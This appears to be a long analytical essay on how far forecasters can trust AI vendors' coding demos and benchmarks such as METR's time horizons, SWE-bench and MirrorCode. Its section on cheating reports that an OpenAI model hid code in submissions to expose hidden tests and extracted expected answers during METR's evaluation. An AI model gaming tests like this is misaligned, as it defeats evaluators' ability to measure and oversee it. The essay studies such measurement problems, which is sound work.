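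In the second half of 2024, a writer replying to Aschenbrenner thought the gap between chatbots and agents looked "stubbornly large". They mentioned Devin as the closest thing to a powerful use of long documents and codebases, "but that doesn't work very well". On 22 December 2024, two days after OpenAI announced o3's results, the writer added a note conceding that Aschenbrenner had apparently known more than they did. This is the best single case for the backlash hypothesis, but it's weak because the writer's main objection was that models lost track of what they were doing, and Devin was only an example. The writer also gave no probability, so nobody can say how far off they were.

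In 2025, a researcher known on LessWrong for doubting language models made a better-specified sceptical forecast. They suspected that much of the recent progress was an illusion created by training to the benchmarks, and predicted that METR's measurements would reveal this before time horizons reached eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and the researcher conceded a bet to Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*. The forecast was clearly too low, but the researcher's stated reasons were poor play at Pokémon, a shortage of original mathematics and doubts about benchmarks, not a debunked demo.

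Other sceptical claims have held up or can't be scored yet. A commenter under *On Devin* argued that working out what a confused customer wants is harder than writing code to a specification. Cognition's own review of Devin in late 2025 described much the same weakness. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that Aschenbrenner's assumptions needed more scrutiny and set out obstacles to AGI by 2027. That date can't be scored for another year.

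Some forecasters who were not sceptics also expected too little. In 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, and Cotra both decided that their recent forecasts for software had been too cautious. Progress was fast enough to surprise even people who followed the measurements closely, so a forecast that was too low is poor evidence of a backlash against the demos.

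### What would show cause

All of these records share a selection problem, because people who comment on a launch, bet on it or answer a survey from an AI newsletter already care about the subject. The records leave out people who watched the Devin video and changed their career plans without posting about it, as well as people who saw it and were indifferent.

Cognition also released its videos and its benchmark score together, so a forecaster who became more optimistic in March 2024 could have been responding to either. The demo could even have changed the outcome being forecast. One commenter under *On Devin* argued that such products mattered because impressive results would persuade investors to pay for much larger training runs. If that happened, Devin's launch helped make optimistic forecasts come true, and comparing those forecasts with later progress can't show whether the launch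 distorted them.

An experiment at the next big launch would tell us more than another search through old comments. Researchers could randomly assign some forecasters to see the promotional video and the technical report, and others to see only the report. If individual forecasts vary by about 25 percentage points, around 100 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of ten points. The AI Digest's survey had more than 400 respondents, so recruiting 200 seems feasible. Finding out whether the shift made forecasts better or worse would take longer, because researchers would need to repeat the experiment over many launches and wait for the outcomes.

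## Is independent measurement a better guide?

Forecasters who ignore launch videos and read only test scores still have to trust the tests. By the end of 2026, OpenAI had withdrawn its support for two leading coding benchmarks, and METR had warned that its own best-known measurements were unreliable for the strongest models. Few tests were fully independent, which requires that the vendor have no control over the tasks, the scoring or what the tester publishes.

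Some measurement errors overstate what agents can do, which mostly hurts buyers. Others understate it, which is more dangerous for a risk assessor, who needs to know what an agent can do at its best.

### Tests that pass unfinished work

The best evidence on how much automated tests overstate the abilities of coding agents comes from a study METR published in March 2026. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench, reviewed 296 AI-written changes on GitHub and decided whether they would merge them. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

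That figure includes a correction for noisy reviewing. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without telling the maintainers which they were. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score and divides every result by it, so a model whose changes are approved 34% of the time scores 50%. Without the correction, the maintainers' scores would be a third to a half of the automated ones.

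Dividing by 68% assumes that whatever made reviewers refuse good human work affected the AI's work equally. The 68% is also uncertain. It comes from only 47 changes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and a raw score of 34% could be anywhere from 43% to 63% after correction. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

Some of the rejections were about style and project conventions, but in others the change broke something else or didn't fix the issue. METR cautions that the agents had no chance to revise, whereas human contributors usually get comments and try again. It also thinks better instructions could have prevented many of the rejections. But the maintainers overlooked missing tests, which they would normally have asked for. The study measures the quality of an agent's first draft, which is what people tend to think a benchmark score measures.

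METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons.

| Model | Horizon according to the tests | Horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These numbers are rough because SWE-bench issues don't vary much in length, but the gap in level is still large. It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than automated scores, but the difference shrinks to about 4 points, well within the noise, when METR includes only models that were the best available at release. The study gives forecasters good reason to discount the scores but little reason to discount the rate of progress.

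### Remembered answers and broken tests

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one that lowers scores and one that raises them.

One problem is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns trying to get details of each task from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word. This proves that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how many points the exposure added, because a model that remembers one fix may still solve another task without relying on memory.

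The other reason is that many tests reject correct work. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Most often, the tests required implementation details that weren't in the task description. Others checked for whole features that the description didn't mention. One sympy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three, so a model that fixes only the described bug still fails.

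The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model found them hard. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. If no agent could pass those without inside knowledge, an agent that lacked it could score at most about 84%. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, close to that limit, and the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, above it.

Contamination can raise a score and broken tests can lower it, so the two can also offset each other. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, had hidden tests that required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from Django's later release notes. An 80% score could therefore overstate or understate a model's honest ability, and we can't tell which from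 the score alone.

The maintainers in METR's study had found strict tests to be much less of a problem. They reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected good work on only one issue. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests could reject a valid solution, while METR's maintainers asked whether they would merge a particular change that had failed. A test that rejects some valid solutions can still correctly reject a bad one. METR's sample was also small and wasn't random.

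OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, labelled 200 of them as broken, while human engineers labelled 249 as broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the earlier recommendation. The true share could be higher, because nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny.

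This time the auditors also found tests that were too lax. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers named thin tests, which let incomplete fixes through, as the most common fault. The top score also suggests that the faults helped models as well as hindering them. If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 512 are sound. A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587, so it must have passed at least 75 broken ones, through lax tests, good guesses or memory.

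OpenAI, the auditor in both cases, is a vendor. It had a commercial reason to retire SWE-bench Verified, because Anthropic's models had led on it for most of the benchmark's history. But OpenAI also reported that models including its own GPT-5.2 had memorized answers, and retracting its advice about SWE-bench Pro was unflattering. More importantly, the tasks are public, so a rival can read the sympy description and the tests and check whether they match. Checking the percentages, however, would require repeating OpenAI's work.

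### When the agent cheats

Agents can also pass a test by cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with its standard scaffold. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

METR normally scores a cheating run as a failure. By that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts that roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Excluding the cheating runs raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the top of which is more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270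 hours.

None of the three scoring rules is obviously right. Scoring a run as a failure because the model took a shortcut can understate its ability, since it might have been able to do the task properly. Scoring the run as a success credits the model with programming it didn't do, although a risk assessor may care a lot about its skill at breaking out of a test. Discarding these runs left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

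METR didn't consider any of the numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Its independent assessment therefore depended partly on the vendor's figures.

OpenAI also had to approve the text before publication. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

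Five months later, METR had better terms for a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic could still remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But this time METR had the right to disclose the removals and to say whether a finding depended on the removed material.

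That comes closer to Milgrom's salesman, whose customers can tell that he is holding something back. But readers still can't assume that the missing evidence is unflattering. Anthropic said it made the cuts to protect information that could help other AI developers, and a company would want to do that whether or not the evidence was flattering.

### Ability the test doesn't reach

Outside evaluators may fail to get the best out of a model because of poor elicitation, which is the choice of prompts, tools and budget that lets a model perform well. Poor elicitation hid most of what GPT-4 Turbo could do on SWE-bench until the Princeton team built a scaffold for it. The problem is now smaller for fixing issues, but it hasn't gone away. METR's maintainer study used runs from Epoch AI, whose scores tended to be lower than the ones vendors reported for the same models. METR guesses that Epoch AI's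 scaffold was less tuned to the benchmark.

METR tunes its setup on a small group of practice tasks before the real test, and says a whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Customers then have months to find better ways of using the same model. A result from those first weeks is therefore closer to a lower limit on the model's ability than to a final measurement.

A test also stops being informative when agents can do nearly every task in it. In January 2026, METR more than doubled the number of tasks in its suite that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* already describes the new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

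METR's suite has about 230 tasks, none of which would take a person more than 30 hours. To find the task length at which an agent's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs to see the agent fail. When a strong agent fails only a handful of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on which few long tasks the suite includes.

The estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is so high because hardly any tasks in the suite are hard enough to rule out a much longer horizon. METR showed in a March 2026 note how far reasonable changes to the analysis could move the estimate.

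| Analysis | 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Pretend it passed every task under 15 minutes | about 9 hours |
| Correct for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use only private tasks and correct for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row is strange because a better performance gives a lower score. A few silly failures on easy tasks make METR's fitted curve slope gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve falls more steeply and the 50% horizon shrinks, while the 80% horizon almost doubles.

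The noise correction adjusts for tasks whose recorded human time is wrong. METR calculated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The longest recorded times tend to be overestimates because they are likely to include some from people who happened to work slowly. METR considers its correction very uncertain.

Dropping the public tasks probably doesn't test for contamination. Almost all of the change comes from four public tasks in machine learning research, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR attributed the difference to how much a few tasks can affect the result.

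METR's November 2026 update partly fixes this by including much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the update's more open-ended tasks but said a fuller understanding would require much more research.

Longer tasks are harder to measure accurately. Paying several professionals to spend weeks on the same task is expensive, so testers will have to estimate more of the human times. When METR compared such estimates with real attempts on its older suite, 80% were within a factor of four of the true time, which is less accurate than a single timed attempt. Open-ended work needs human judges, who disagree, as the maintainers did. The title of the update by Kinniment and colleagues describes capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

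### Should forecasters ignore the graph?

Some critics think METR's time-horizon graph is too flawed to fix. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from it, so it shouldn't change anyone's forecast, and that people should look for better information elsewhere.

Witkin's strongest objections concern the measurements of how long the tasks took humans. The original study had about three successful attempts per task, by engineers whom METR had recruited mainly through its employees' contacts. METR paid them by the hour and offered bonuses for speed, but Witkin points out that only the fastest person on each task got the largest bonus, so most would have earned more by going slowly. The engineers were also unfamiliar with the work. When METR tried some issues from its own codebase, its staff finished them 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders.

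He also objects to the tasks. Most of the graph comes from one collection of tasks, and about a third of that collection had public solutions, which models may have seen in training. On the messier half of the tasks, which most resembles real work, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time.

METR accepts the point about unfamiliarity but argues that the agent doesn't know the codebase either, so a fair comparison is with a new hire or a freelancer. By that comparison, the graph accurately shows what it measures, but a manager who expects the agent to do what an experienced employee does in a day will be badly disappointed.

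A common defence is that slow baseliners inflate every task's completion time by the same factor, which leaves the trend unchanged. Witkin replies that the inflation is probably uneven. An expert might finish a long task in far less time but couldn't save much on a very short one, so the real curve could be much flatter.

If METR's human times were exactly right for 4-minute tasks but 18 times too long for 12-hour ones, Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, would stay at 4 minutes, and Opus 4.6 would drop from 12 hours to 40 minutes. That would still be a tenfold rise in 23 months, or a doubling about every seven months. Errors of this size could make progress look twice as fast as it is, but they couldn't produce the whole trend.

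The human times may also be too short. METR averages only successful attempts, so it leaves out a person who works for ten hours and gives up, even though the failure suggests that the task is long. ErnestScribbler, whose reanalysis hardly changed the doubling time, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

*How to game the METR plot* makes the more specific complaint that only 14 tasks fall between one and four hours, the range of the best models' horizons during 2025. The fitted curve also draws on shorter and longer tasks, but METR's own experiment with the 15-minute tasks shows that failures on easy tasks can shift the estimate for hard ones by hours. Fourteen tasks are too few to rank two models with similar scores. METR (2026) agrees, and says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

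The critics' strongest challenge is to what the horizon means outside the suite. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. It estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* questions whether a single length can describe minds so unlike those of animals, and argues that such forecasts have attracted discussion more than they have reduced ignorance.

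Ramez Naam's comparison with company data suggests that the trend may not carry over either. He used benchmark scores to extrapolate an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal research work, which would be about 12 minutes. He also finds that the gap widened between June and October. His extrapolation has the weaknesses described earlier, and the real-work figures come from vendors. Still, vendors have little reason to make their models look bad, and the gap is much larger than baseliners' pay could explain.

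One reader replied to Witkin that the graph clearly contains some signal, so the right amount to update "is not zero". The reader asked critics to make testable predictions about where the trend would fail. In an exchange published by Transformer, Witkin conceded that the graph is "decent evidence" that AI is improving at software engineering, but said that people already knew this. He sees no way to learn how much or how fast it is improving.

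He is right about how much, at least for the strongest models, but too pessimistic about how fast. Someone who knew in March 2024 that agents were improving could have expected them to do day-long tasks reliably in two years or in twenty. A trend that holds despite a large error in the human times helps to choose between those forecasts, but only for tidy software tasks that a program can score. Many people who share the graph seem to claim much more than that.

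### What a flawed test still provides

The size of every error described so far can be roughly estimated because the testers counted their attempts. Maintainers reject about half of the changes that pass the benchmark, so an agent that scores 75% might succeed 37% of the time in practice, and one that scores 15% might succeed 7% of the time. A buyer could still easily tell the two apart. The hand-picked video favoured the better agent by only 1.04 to 1, and no correction can improve that ratio while the number of discarded runs is unknown.

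When the tasks are fixed, outsiders can find mistakes. METR publishes its analysis code and results, so Fithian and ErnestScribbler could each recalculate the horizons under different assumptions without asking the company behind any model. Brown could check the Upwork clip only because the client's request happened to be public, and he couldn't check how many other jobs Cognition had tried.

Benchmarks also become less useful the longer their tasks stay the same, because models are more likely to have trained on the tasks or to solve nearly all of them. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private to slow leaks, which makes them harder for outsiders to inspect. Replacing tasks would normally break the comparison with earlier models, but a tester can rerun those models on the new tasks. METR has done this with models going back to GPT-4 from March 2023, so its newer suite still covers three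 years of progress. By contrast, nobody outside Cognition can retest the March 2024 version of Devin on another Upwork job.

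## When did demos reveal what measurement missed?

In early 2026 two companies published coding projects much longer than anything in METR's task suite, where no task would take a person more than 30 hours. Anthropic's agents wrote a compiler, and agents at Cursor, a programming-tool start-up, wrote a web browser. Two experienced forecasters then decided that agents were more advanced than they had thought, partly because of projects like these. Later tests mostly supported their new view, at least for software that a computer can check.

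### The compiler

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes having 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the language C. In two weeks, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working version of Linux for three processor families, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

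The agents wrote the code without anyone supervising each step, but Carlini did a lot of work to support them. The headline of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is therefore roughly accurate. Carlini found good test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. When the agents tried to compile Linux, all 16 kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established free compiler, as a reference. His software compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the result didn't run, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, so each agent could look for a different bug.

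Carlini also listed what didn't work. The compiler needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Its own tools for assembling a finished program were buggy, so he used GCC's in the demo video. Even with every optimisation on, it produced less efficient code than GCC with every optimisation off. He tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that already worked.

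Anthropic released the compiler's source code, and Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system and the Swift language, reviewed it. In *The Claude C Compiler*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) describes Lattner as generally impressed. Lattner also argued that design and stewardship matter more once AI automates coding.

### The browser

Cursor's project was bigger and much messier. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, published on 14 January, reports that hundreds of agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Cursor had first treated all the agents as equals, but they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. It then split them into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which completed them. Another agent decided after each cycle whether to continue. Lin mentions trillions of tokens but doesn't give a price.

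Cursor CEO Michael Truell posted on X that the browser "kind of works" and that the agents had run for a week without human intervention. The post drew over 6 million views, according to Goldman (2026) in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*.

Cursor had put the source code on GitHub, so other people could try it. Two days after Lin's post, the pseudonymous developer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors. The developer checked the last 100 saved versions and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor had given no build instructions and hadn't identified a version that worked. Lin's post never stated that the browser worked, as embedding-shapes pointed out, but Truell's more or less did.

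Cursor soon added instructions. On 19 January, Willison's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post that borrows Lin's title, described building the browser and getting a working window. So "kind of works" became true for outsiders within a week, but a version repaired after public criticism is weaker evidence of what the agents had managed alone. Willison (2026) reports in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* that Lin later said he had never meant the browser to be usable software and had picked the task because web standards specify it so thoroughly.

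The most convincing browser came from the critic, embedding-shapes. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how embedding-shapes, annoyed by the hype, spent three days directing a single agent. It wrote 20,000 lines of code that displayed real web pages, relying on the operating system to draw text and images. Cursor's project had reached about 1.6 million lines by then, 80 times as many. Line count is evidently a terrible measure of what agents have achieved. But a skilled developer steered the agent throughout, so the smaller browser can't support Truell's claim about agents working by themselves.

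### Two forecasters change their minds

In January, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. METR's long-run trend pointed to a little under 20, and she had added a few hours in case progress was speeding up. By early March she thought 24 was much too low.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra gave two main reasons for revising her forecast. First, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. She didn't take the figure literally because the margin of error was wide, but Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Second, agents had written a browser and a C compiler and ported a huge game, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra now guessed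 that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year on tasks like METR's.

The new measurement alone could have justified most of that revision. Starting from 12 hours in February, the horizon would rise well above 24 hours in ten months, to about 32 hours if it doubled every seven months and about 82 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months.

Cotra had an argument for how agents might get the extra boost they need to pass 100 hours. A month-long project splits into pieces fairly well, though an hour of debugging does not. If most big projects are made up of smaller ones, agents that can dependably finish 80-hour tasks might keep working on projects of any size. She doubted this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

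So far, her upward revision looks too large. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, which is far above her January median but far below 100 hours. It's too early to score the revised guess, though, because the year isn't over, newer models have come out, and METR has changed its tasks.

Ryan Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. In his post for Redwood Research, he explained that several models in a row had beaten his expectations, that he expected companies to put much more computing power into training, and that he had seen agents complete enormous programming jobs. His examples were the compiler, some hacking results, unreleased work from METR and Epoch AI, and his own trials.

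Launch videos never show the trials. Greenblatt set agents two programming projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years, and judged that they did 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one, the agents matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, but their version had bugs and missing features. In the other, they made something impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative.

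He had spent an hour or two writing guidance and had to remind the agents to keep going and tidy up their code. On a heavily studied research problem, the agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They mostly made small adjustments and weren't good at finding better ideas.

### Why easy checking matters so much

Greenblatt had expected time horizons on easily checked programming tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. He later raised that ratio to about 20, and thought more than 100 was plausible. Opus 4.6's time horizon on METR's tasks was 12 hours, so a ratio of 20 implies 240 hours, or six working weeks. The estimate covers only tasks that are easy to check and don't need new ideas.

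On such a job, an agent can write tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat this until the budget runs out. A bad decision wastes time but doesn't have to ruin the project.

A toy calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a job has $n$ steps and the agent gets each one right with probability $p$. After a mistake, its checks miss the problem with probability $m$. Otherwise, it notices and tries again. The chance of ending with every step right is

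$$\left(\frac{p}{p+(1-p)m}\right)^n$$

For an agent that gets 90% of steps right on a job of 100 steps, the results are as follows.

| Share of mistakes the checks miss | Chance that the whole job ends up right |
|---|---|
| All of them | about 1 in 38,000 |
| Half | 0.4% |
| One in ten | 33% |
| One in a hundred | 89% |
| None | 100% |

The agent is equally skilled in every row. The table simplifies real projects, where steps depend on one another and an agent may repeat the same mistake on every attempt, but it suggests why Carlini put most of his effort into tests. He wrote that the checking had to be "nearly perfect" or Claude would solve the wrong problem. The table may also explain part of Cursor's trouble. A single standard command would have revealed the 34 errors, and embedding-shapes suspected that the agents had never run it.

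Easy checking helps during training too, but Greenblatt thinks it helps more while the agent is working. He sees a wide gap between tasks that agents can check themselves and tasks that only the company can check during training, and a much narrower gap between that second group and tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

Greenblatt also gave evidence against a faster timeline. Agents' judgement was poor in many fields and was improving substantially more slowly than their general abilities. They did a lot of "stupid stuff" when he tried to automate research projects. The code in his two big projects was low quality, though he thought he had since found ways to make it mostly acceptable. He expected horizons at 90% reliability to be hours or days, even on easily checked work. He thought horizons were two or three times shorter on typical tasks inside AI companies than on METR's suite.

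These reservations matter for his forecast because much of AI research involves expensive experiments or judgements about which idea to try. An agent that can write a compiler may still choose the wrong experiment. The failures Hong found when testing models on Epoch AI's own work are consistent with this.

### How this differed from the Upwork video

Critics of the Upwork clip had only a recording and a public job advertisement to work from, while critics of the compiler and the browser had the code. Access to the code mattered most for the browser, because a stranger could run it and publish the error message within two days. It also let Lattner judge how well the agents had designed the compiler, which a video could not have shown.

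Released code doesn't remove the selection problem, though. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, an agent with a 12-hour horizon still has about a 5% chance of completing a project that would take a person 500 hours, or about three months. Twenty attempts across the industry would then have a nearly two-in-three chance of producing at least one success to publish. So a single compiler doesn't contradict METR's measurement.

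The compiler is stronger evidence because Carlini had been setting the same project for the whole Claude 4 series. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real project. So he had chosen the task and seen models fail at it before Opus 4.6 was available. He works for the vendor and could have left another failure unreported, but this is still much less selective than picking the best of many demos.

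The agents may also have been reproducing other people's work from memory. Claude had no internet access during the compiler project, but it had very likely seen some of the many freely available C compilers during training. Greenblatt reports that some of the huge tasks he saw agents complete had no such solutions on the internet, which is good evidence that memory isn't the whole explanation. Readers can't check his claim, though, because he deliberately didn't name the tasks.

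His trials were more useful to him than they can be to anyone else, because he knew what he had asked for, how often he had stepped in and which runs had disappointed him. Readers of his post have only his summary. Since he doesn't sell coding agents, that summary is stronger evidence than a vendor's demo reel, but weaker than a test anyone can repeat.

### Measurement catches up

Epoch AI and METR announced *MirrorCode* in April 2026 and released it in full in June. It tests whether an agent can rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 targets range from small utilities to tools for biology and cryptography. The agent can run the original program any number of times, read the documentation and try some example tests. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including hidden ones.

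Cheating is harder here than on most coding benchmarks. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests, so memorising the visible answers doesn't work, and it scores the code on a separate machine that doesn't have the original program. It also told agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a person without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. That range includes the six weeks implied by Greenblatt's ratio, but the estimate is very loose. The result is also not a fully independent check on Greenblatt, because unreleased results from METR and Epoch AI were among his reasons for changing his mind.

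*Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes the researchers' finding that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and that four more had a run scoring above 99%. These figures measure capability because they describe the best of many attempts, but the average is more useful for judging reliability. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 solved 56% overall, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%.

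The Decoder also reports that no model solved any of the largest programs, but the researchers count pkl, a 61,000-line configuration language from Apple, among the successes. The difference probably comes from the strict pass mark. Even the best versions of gotree failed one test out of 2,001, a flaw few users would notice.

MirrorCode confirms the main thing the compiler suggested, that agents can build large programs alone when they have an exact specification and can check their work. Unlike the compiler demo, it used tasks the vendors didn't choose, counted the failures, and relied on a simple scaffold instead of a specially arranged team of 16 agents. Models may have seen the original programs in training. But when Epoch AI screened for memorised code, it found that models succeeded on programs the screen didn't flag and failed on some that it did, so memory is unlikely to explain most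 of the results.

The benchmark also shows that earlier tests missed part of this ability because their budgets were too small. Many coding benchmarks allow between $1 and $10 per task, even for tasks that would take a person weeks. One MirrorCode run, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also highlights, cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, succeeding only on simpler programs. Longer, more expensive runs could therefore have revealed in 2025 some of what looked like a sudden jump in early 2026.

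But rebuilding an existing program, as with Bun, suits agents unusually well, and customers seldom have a finished version of the software they want.

*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a test that is closer to ordinary commissions. It comes from Replit, which sells a coding agent and uses the test to choose models for it. Agents build 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests, and another agent then tries out each finished product as a user would. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the checks, but at most 65% of their builds worked completely. Each product has about 32 checks, so if each check had an independent 98% chance of passing, only 52% of builds would pass them all. The gap is closing quickly. One family of models went from 3% to 53% fully working builds on the public products in three releases.

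Code quality remains a weakness, as Greenblatt found. Snorkel AI publishes a benchmark that tracks how code deteriorates over 36 problems with 196 checkpoints. Leading agents such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solved only 14% to 16% of checkpoints on its strictest measure, compared with around 70% on the measure of core functions.

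## How should forecasters and risk assessors weight a vendor's demonstration?

When a company releases a video of an agent finishing an impressive job, the usual reaction is to ask whether to believe it. It is more useful to ask four narrower questions:

1. Can an agent do this kind of work at all?
2. How often does it succeed?
3. What does a success cost, including human help?
4. When will it be routine?

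A genuine demo shows that the agent can do the task in the video, and perhaps very similar ones. It can't show how often the agent succeeds, because viewers don't know how many runs the vendor threw away. It helps forecasters estimate cost only if the vendor publishes what the run cost and describes what people did during it.

Success rate and cost belong together, because a buyer needs both to decide whether to delegate. Suppose a job costs $h$ to do by hand, an agent's attempt costs $c$, and checking the result costs $v$. If a person has to start from scratch after a failure, delegating saves money on average when

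$$p>\frac{c+v}{h}$$

where $p$ is the agent's success rate. Take a two-hour job with half an hour of checking and an agent's fee worth six minutes of the checker's time. The agent then has to succeed more than 30% of the time. One that succeeds 15% of the time wastes money and one that succeeds 75% of the time saves a lot, and a hand-picked clip barely distinguishes the two. The formula also flatters agents, because it assumes that the checker spots every failure and gives up promptly. When an Answer.AI developer spent hours helping Devin with a 90-minute feature, even a guaranteed success would have been a loss.

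### From occasional success to routine

Forecasting when something will be routine takes a starting success rate and a speed of improvement. On METR's success curve, every doubling of the time horizon raises the log-odds of success on a given task by the same amount, so the number of doublings needed to go from a success rate of $p$ to one of $q$ is

$$D=\frac{\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{b\ln 2}$$

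where $b$ is the steepness of the curve. GPT-5's published horizons imply $b=0.815$, which gives these waiting times.

| Change in success rate | Doublings | Wait if horizons double every 3.6 months | Wait if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 2.5 | 9 months | 17 months |
| 15% to 80% | 5.5 | 20 months | 39 months |
| 50% to 99% | 8.1 | 29 months | 57 months |
| 15% to 99% | 11.2 | 40 months | 78 months |

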